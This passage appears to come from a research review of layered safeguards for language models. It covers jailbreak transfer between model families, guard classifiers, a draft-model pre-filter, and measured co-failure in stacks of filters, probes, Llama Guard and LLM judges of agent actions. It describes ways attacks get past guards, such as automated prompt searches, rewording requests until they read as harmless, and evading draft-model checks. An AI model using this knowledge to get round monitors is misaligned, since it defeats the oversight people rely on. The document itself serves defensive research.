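That calculation assumes that a correlation measured on shop labels also holds for jailbreaks, which is a big assumption. A model usually gets an exam question wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, but it may miss an attack because the attacker's text misled it, even though it would recognise the same request in plain words. Even if the average correlation is low, an attacker could still search for inputs that both models get wrong.

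### Shared faults, or more work for the attacker

On a pessimistic reading of this evidence, model families share faults because they learn from similar data and train for similar goals. Some attacks support this reading. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attack that a model learned by practising on Qwen2.5 succeeded 57.8% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, without further tuning.

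On an optimistic reading, model families differ enough to force an attacker to do more work. The same attack raised Llama 4's refusal rate from 19.2% to 30.1%. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), attacks tuned to one defended model transferred to another when the models and their defences were similar, but attacks tuned to Mistral and Qwen models never worked on a defended Llama model.

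Guards that read images can differ even more. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes images altered to make a guard flag harmless content. The altered images worked 76% to 86% of the time on the guard they were made for, but at most 3.7% of the time on others, which process images with different components. These attacks cause false alarms, so they are only indirect evidence about when guards miss harmful content.

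Both readings can be right because attacks exploit different things. An attack that relies on a common tendency, such as readily following instructions, can work on any model with that tendency, while an attack tuned by search to one model's weights may depend on details that other models lack.

Using a checker from a different model family than the target makes an attacker do extra work only if one of the two models is hidden, because the attacker then needs an attack that transfers to a model they can't run. An attacker who can run both models can test attacks on them directly.

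### Guards from several vendors under the same attacks

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested eight checkers on the same attacks. Five were general language models from the GPT and GLM families, instructed to judge the input. Two were Meta classifiers, and one was Jev, a commercial checker that returns only probabilities. Each test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs.

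One attack on the input filters got past 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks and 54% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 9% of Jev's. Shared weaknesses would produce such similar rates for the two related judges. But Jev's lower rate may also reflect its different design and its strictness, since it flagged 27% of harmless requests, while the language-model judges flagged 9% to 17%. Li and colleagues add that letting the attack messages through was not always a mistake.

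Another attack had opposite effects on two classifiers from Meta. The added text made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged, but it made Prompt Guard 2 flag more attacks. The two classifiers have different designs and were doing different tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer either.

Guards from different developers can also have the same general weakness. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested five guards and found that one broad type of attack could defeat at least 93% of each guard's correct detections, although the most effective version differed between guards. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, all ten guards, from six developers, were less accurate on new attacks than on public test prompts. The drop ranged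 from 6.5 percentage points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B to 57.2 for Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score. Perhaps many guards are trained on the same public datasets. Neither result shows whether two guards miss the same individual prompts.

No published study appears to have changed only the guard's family while keeping everything else the same. A good test would fine-tune guards from two base models, A and B, on the same data and put each in front of a target from each family. If $m_{AB}$ is the share of attacks that get past a guard from family A and a target from family B, the effect of being related is

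$$\frac{(m_{AA} + m_{BB}) - (m_{AB} + m_{BA})}{2}$$

If one guard is better than the other, it lowers one term on each side of the minus sign, so its quality roughly cancels out. The same goes for a target that refuses more. A positive result would mean that related pairs fail together more often than unrelated ones.

Existing studies only partly test checkers from a different model family. McKenzie and colleagues put a Gemma guard and a Qwen guard around a Qwen target, but had no Gemma target. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the model that analysed requests, they used two closely related versions of Vicuna. Yang found that, in agent systems, judges from different vendors still missed many of the same cases.

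The vendor's name is also only a rough guide to how much two models have in common. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so a developer who picked those two for variety would have got very little. Neither company had announced any connection.

Comparing models by behaviour may work better than comparing them by provider. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, measured how closely 82 models from 24 providers matched in the meaning of their replies to the same prompts. They then took a defence tuned for one model, which places an example refusal before each prompt, and used it on others. The defence cut the attack success rate by 32.7 points when it came from the model with the most similar behaviour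 and by 28.6 points when it came from a model by the same provider. Under a stricter judge, the gap was smaller, with cuts of 22.1 and 21.2 points.

The defence cut the share of harmless prompts that models answered from 73% to 41%, which is a serious drawback. Helm and colleagues were looking for similar models, while someone building a stack would want different ones. Still, their method needs only the models' replies, so a developer could use it to compare candidate checkers. Angell and colleagues found that some dissimilar models were vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, which is a reason not to rely on that comparison alone.

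### Small draft models as an early warning

Transfer can also help the defender. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, let a very small model answer each request before the target sees it. If a jailbreak works on the small model too, its harmful answers reveal the attack. The system works in three steps:

1. The small model writes 20 draft answers, which the user never sees.
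2. Llama Guard 2 reads the request with each draft and labels it safe or unsafe.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe, the system refuses. Otherwise it sends the request to the target.

The team tested this with three targets, Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium, and two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. The better of the two draft models was OPT-125M, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters as any target. With its drafts, the system missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 reading only the request. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN.

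The system also missed 17.4% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 did when that guard read the target's finished answer, though this varied widely between settings. The system detected an attack in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while the guard took more than five minutes in the slowest case, when it had to wait for Qwen's answer. The system handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as the guard alone, but these were ordinary questions that did not look dangerous.

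The gap between the two attacks fits the idea that the defence depends on transfer. In a separate test, GCG prompts produced harmful answers from the small models up to 88% of the time. For AutoDAN, the highest figure was 53%, and most were below 20%.

"Transfer" may be a misleading word here, however. OPT-125M is a base model with no refusal training, so it might respond harmfully even to a plain harmful request. Its drafts therefore don't show that it shares a weakness with the target. They may help because they spell out what is being requested, which gives the guard more to judge. Testing the drafts on harmful requests with no jailbreak would help separate these explanations.

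An attacker who knows about the drafts would look for a prompt that gets a harmful answer from the target and harmless text from the small model. Cai and colleagues describe such an attack but did not run it. They argue that it would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, which complicates a search that uses both sets of weights. This difference would not stop an attacker who rewrites prompts based on the system's replies, as several attacks tested by Nasr and colleagues did.

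AutoDAN removed most of the benefit, although it was not designed to avoid transfer. An attacker can also exploit the difference in size, because a model with 125 million parameters can't follow many of the complicated or disguised requests that a 70-billion-parameter model can. Its drafts for those requests would be harmless nonsense, and the guard would not flag them. A larger draft model would understand more of these requests but lose some of the speed that makes the design attractive.

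## Measured co-failure in stacks of safeguards

Designers of layered defences often assume, rather than measure, how their layers fail together. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) proposes seven layers for government chatbots and describes the chance of an attack getting past all of them as the product of their separate failure rates. Even if the layers' failures are somewhat correlated, Patil expects layering to make successful attacks ten to a hundred times rarer.

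Two studies from 2026 directly measured joint failures, one in safeguards around a chatbot and the other in checks on AI agents' actions. Both encountered a problem that software engineers had faced forty years earlier.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to get very reliable software by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. In their estimates, they assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

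In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Every program passed 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran each one on a million more tests and compared its outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

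The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, and on two tests eight did. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply only about 126 joint failures. The test statistic was

$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}$$

where $K$ is the number of tests with more than one failure, $n$ is the number of tests, and $P$ is the chance of more than one failure per test under independence. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The result was 100.51.

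Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, more than one recognised only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In other cases, the programs failed together because of faults that seemed unrelated. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

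Critics argued that better development methods would have prevented the correlated failures. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had since tested 20 other programs on 921,000 inputs and had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify that assumption at very low failure rates.

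Redundancy still helped a lot. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of tests on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. Based on the individual failure rates, the vote would have failed around 600 times less often than a single program if the failures had been independent.

### How difficulty alone creates correlation

Two layers can fail together even when they share no flaw, because some inputs are harder than others for both. Yang notes that Eckhardt and Lee showed this in 1985 for separately developed programs. With language models, the difference in difficulty can come from the target model, which complies with some requests more easily than others.

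Suppose an attacker tries to get answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The target model readily answers 800 of them and rarely answers the other 200. Each of two safeguard layers misses 90% of the attacks in the first group and 10% in the second. Within each group, the layers fail independently.

| Requests | Number | Layer A misses | Layer B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the attacker | 800 | 720 | 720 | 648 |
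| Hard for the attacker | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 740 | 650 |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would expect two independent layers to both miss about 548 requests, but these layers both miss 650. The overall phi coefficient is 0.53, even though it is exactly zero within each group.

The cause of joint misses matters when a developer is deciding what to change, but not when predicting how many there will be, because 650 attacks get through either way. If the layers share a flaw, replacing one with a different kind of check should help. If the requests differ in difficulty, a different check of the same strength may do no better, and training the target model to refuse the easy ones may be more useful.

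### Seven safeguards, attacked one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training:

- A likelihood filter blocks text containing improbable sequences of words.
- A token-anomaly filter blocks text with unusual surface patterns.
- Llama Guard 3, a guard model, reads both the request and the answer.
- A refusal prefix is added text that nudges the target towards refusing.
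- A perturbation test makes altered copies of the prompt, has the target answer each one, and returns an answer from the majority, whether that is to refuse or to comply.
- Two hidden-state probes read the target's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer.

They first asked whether two safeguards are weak on the same behaviours (harmful tasks) when an attacker targets each safeguard separately. The attacker was an automated search that recombined readable prompts, with a median of 720 tries per behaviour. It received a score based on the target's token probabilities and a signal showing whether the safeguard had blocked each prompt. The team ran the search on 100 behaviours and recorded where it succeeded.

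The first version of the study, from August 2026, found that failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of safeguards it could measure, with phi between 0.30 and 0.75. It left out the pairs with Llama Guard, which let almost nothing through. In one measured pair, the search broke 66% of behaviours through the likelihood filter and 68% through the middle-layer probe. If the failures were independent, it would have broken 45% through both, but it broke 58%.

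The November 2026 revision changes how to read those correlations. In the first version, each search ran only once, and searches could share a stream of random numbers. If neither of two safeguards blocked anything, the search against one could repeat the search against the other, making the two safeguards appear to fail together. In the revision, each search had its own random numbers and ran three times.

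As a control, the team also ran the same attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguard and measured how consistently the same behaviours broke across runs.

| Comparison | Phi |
|---|---|
| Two attacks on the model with no safeguard | 0.620 on average (0.564 to 0.658) |
| The two hidden-state probes | 0.646 |
| All fifteen pairs without Llama Guard | 0.488 to 0.646 |
| Six pairs with Llama Guard | 0.014 to 0.110 |

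The two probes had the highest correlation of any pair, but it was only 0.026 above the average for the unprotected model, whose three estimates differed from each other by more than that. This attack produces a correlation of about 0.6 even without safeguards, so a correlation of that size is not strong evidence that two safeguards share a weakness. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, produced lower correlations but a similar result. The unprotected runs had a phi of 0.296, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.030.

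The search got past Llama Guard on only about 3% of behaviours, which limits how high phi can go. Llama Guard's low figures therefore don't mean that it complemented the other layers. For Llama Guard and the likelihood filter, the highest possible phi is about 0.11, almost exactly what the team measured, so the filter seems to have missed everything that Llama Guard missed.

### Why the cause remains unknown

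To estimate how much of the correlation came from difficulty, Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a model in which the chance of breaking behaviour $i$ through safeguard $d$ is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(b_{d,i} = 1) = \alpha_d + u_i$$

The logit converts a probability to an unbounded scale. The term $\alpha_d$ measures how easily the safeguard fails, and $u_i$ measures how easy the behaviour is to break, whatever the safeguard. The model has no term for a weakness shared by two particular safeguards, so any correlation it predicts comes from some behaviours being easier to break than others. It predicted an average phi of 0.487 for the fifteen pairs, compared with 0.585 in the data.

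A second method compared behaviours that were equally easy to break with no safeguard present. This cut the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. Difficulty accounts for 83% of the correlation by the first estimate and 71% by the second.

The remaining correlation could come from the target model, which the team had expected to be the common cause because every safeguard in the stack is built around it. It could also come from the choice of test behaviours or from the language model that graded the answers. To isolate the target's role, the team would have to change the target while keeping the safeguards fixed, which this experiment doesn't do.

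The first version tried to find pairs with a shared mechanism by comparing only behaviours of similar difficulty. Initially, the two probes were the only pair still clearly linked. When the team graded every answer five times and took the majority verdict, the link between the probes became much weaker, and two pairs of unrelated safeguards also passed the test. When the team recalibrated the filters and probes on other data, it could no longer calculate the test for the two probes, and the only pair to pass was the likelihood filter with the early-layer probe. Because the result depended on such choices, the team concluded that it could not identify the cause from its data.

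In the revised tests on Vicuna, neither probe blocked any of the final attack prompts, so whether an attack succeeded depended only on whether the target gave a harmful answer. The probes' correlation of 0.646 is therefore in effect another measurement of the unprotected model, and is almost no evidence of whether two checks that read the same activations fail together.

The middle-layer probe did block 89 of 100 undisguised requests. The early-layer probe blocked only 21. It distinguished two harmless collections of text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so it was probably detecting topics more than harm.

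### Showing every layer the same prompt

In a deployed stack, a single prompt has to pass every safeguard. Tests that attack each safeguard separately can't measure how often that happens, because the attacker can write a different prompt for each one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore took the 800 final prompts from all their searches, including the one against the unprotected model, and tested each prompt on every safeguard and on the target with no safeguard. The table shows the results on Vicuna. The third column is the phi coefficient between attack success with and without the safeguard, so a value of 1 means the safeguard changed none of the outcomes.

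| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Phi with no safeguard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Refusal prefix | – | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation test | – | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Llama Guard | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a phi of 1.000 with each other because both let every prompt through and returned whatever the target wrote. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a statistical text filter and a probe on the model's internals have identical blind spots. A correlation between two safeguards is hard to interpret unless the same test also includes the unprotected model.

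The number of blocked prompts can be just as misleading. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more often than Vicuna, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its phi with no safeguard was 0.965 because nearly all of those prompts would have failed without it. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would otherwise have succeeded, so its phi was 0.520.

These tests on shared prompts used only one run of each search, so there is no estimate of how much the figures would vary.

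### Attacking the assembled stack

The team also ran the search against whole stacks. The middle column below gives the share of behaviours for which the separate attacks got past every member of the stack. A developer could make this estimate without testing the stack as a whole.

| Stack | Strongest member alone | Estimate from separate attacks | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
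| Six, without Llama Guard | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| The two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |

The seven-layer stack did not do measurably better than Llama Guard alone. Without Llama Guard, the other six layers together did somewhat better than the best of them alone, but the improvement was smaller than estimated. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the estimates and the assembled stacks to interactions between the layers, but luck in the search probably explains much of it. A search against the unprotected model succeeds on 74% of behaviours, but repeated searches don't always succeed on the same ones. With a phi of 0.620 between their outcomes, two searches would both succeed on only about 67%, which is also the estimate for the two probes, even though the probes blocked nothing. Because the estimates combine separate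 attacks, they require the attacker to get lucky once per layer, so a stack can look stronger than the unprotected model even if its layers do nothing.

The first version of the study found the opposite for the six layers. The predicted success rate, based on separate attacks, was 19%, but the direct attack never succeeded because the search found no prompt that all six would accept. The revised search started from prompts that worked on the unprotected model and kept blocked prompts to build on. The revision also set looser thresholds for the text filters. A result of zero can mean that the search was too weak, since a different search on a similar stack succeeded on more than half the behaviours.

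Refusals of harmless requests give clearer evidence of interaction. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, and with Llama Guard it refused 26. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. The refusal prefix and the perturbation test change the target's input, which affects what later layers receive. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

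Llama Guard's strength also depended on the attack. With the guard in place, the first search succeeded on 3% of behaviours, making 720 tries per behaviour. The second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, succeeded on 19% with only about 24 tries per behaviour. Its success rate without any safeguard was 22%, so the guard hardly reduced it. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard flagged the first attacker's prompts as jailbreaks, while the second attacker reworded requests until they read as harmless. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have kept Llama Guard and dropped the other safeguards.

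Llama Guard failed so rarely in the main test that the study provides little evidence about whether it fails on the same inputs as the other layers. Correlated failures are easiest to measure in weak safeguards, which developers have the least reason to use.

### Hand-written rules and model judges

Every safeguard in that stack surrounds one target model, and most of those that could block a prompt did almost nothing against the main attack. Yang's October 2026 study tested more capable checks in a different setting. An AI agent proposes an action, such as running a command or changing a cloud setting, and each check decides whether to allow it. The checks were a layer of hand-written text patterns and four language-model judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). They judged 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. None of the actions had been adapted to get past these checks.

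A check could also send an action to a human for review. The study had no human reviewers, so it isn't obvious how to score these cases, and Yang reports the results both ways. The table gives the median phi, with the range in brackets.

| Pair | Review counts as caught | Review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.342 (0.146 to 0.604) | 0.430 (0.328 to 0.603) |
| Rules and one judge | 0.002 (−0.038 to 0.041) | 0.014 (−0.025 to 0.051) |

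All six pairs of judges had significantly correlated misses, including pairs whose judges came from different vendors. None of the four pairs that combined rules with a judge did.

To express what this means for a stack, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same protection:

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. Two independent layers give a value of 2. Two judges that each missed 10.5% and together missed 5.2% give 1.3. The rules missed more on their own (13.4%), but pairing one of those judges with the rules instead of with the other judge lowered the joint miss rate to 1.3%, which gives a value of about 2.1.

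The same thing happened in larger stacks. When review counted as a miss, groups of three judges that included GPT-5.5 missed 19 to 25 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding the rules caught 17 to 22 of those misses, while adding the remaining judge caught zero to six.

Improving a layer's own accuracy didn't necessarily help the stack. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but caught a few that the judges had missed.

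The main figures overstate how well the rules work, though, because the developers had tuned the rule layer on one of the three collections of actions and, on the largest, had added a rule whenever a case revealed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions on each of these two collections, but 52.9% on the third, which covered cloud and infrastructure systems that the default rules were not written for. On that collection, combining rules with a judge had no consistent advantage over combining two judges. It included only 87 dangerous actions, too few to show whether the rules still failed independently.

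Results were less favourable on 558 risky code snippets from another research team. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. Misses by the rules and a judge still overlapped less than misses by two judges, but they were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Much of the remaining correlation was associated with the difficulty of the cases.

Rules and judges could be correlated even if a limited sample shows little correlation, so Yang set a range in advance that would count as close enough to independence. Yang couldn't show that any of the four pairs lay within that range, and so doesn't claim to have shown that rules and judges are independent.

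The reason the judges fail together is also uncertain. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of their extra joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it and scored reviews. Yang also checked whether disguised commands were a shared weakness, and found that disguised actions got past both judges in a pair less often than other actions did. Few disguised actions got past any pair, so this evidence is weak, but it does not support the idea that the same disguises were fooling both judges.

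Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring the assembled stack, and warns that adding a layer of text patterns is not enough. Persuasive text doesn't change a rule's result, but an attacker who knows the patterns can write a dangerous action that matches none of them. That leaves only the judges, and adding more of them reduces misses much less than their separate miss rates suggest.
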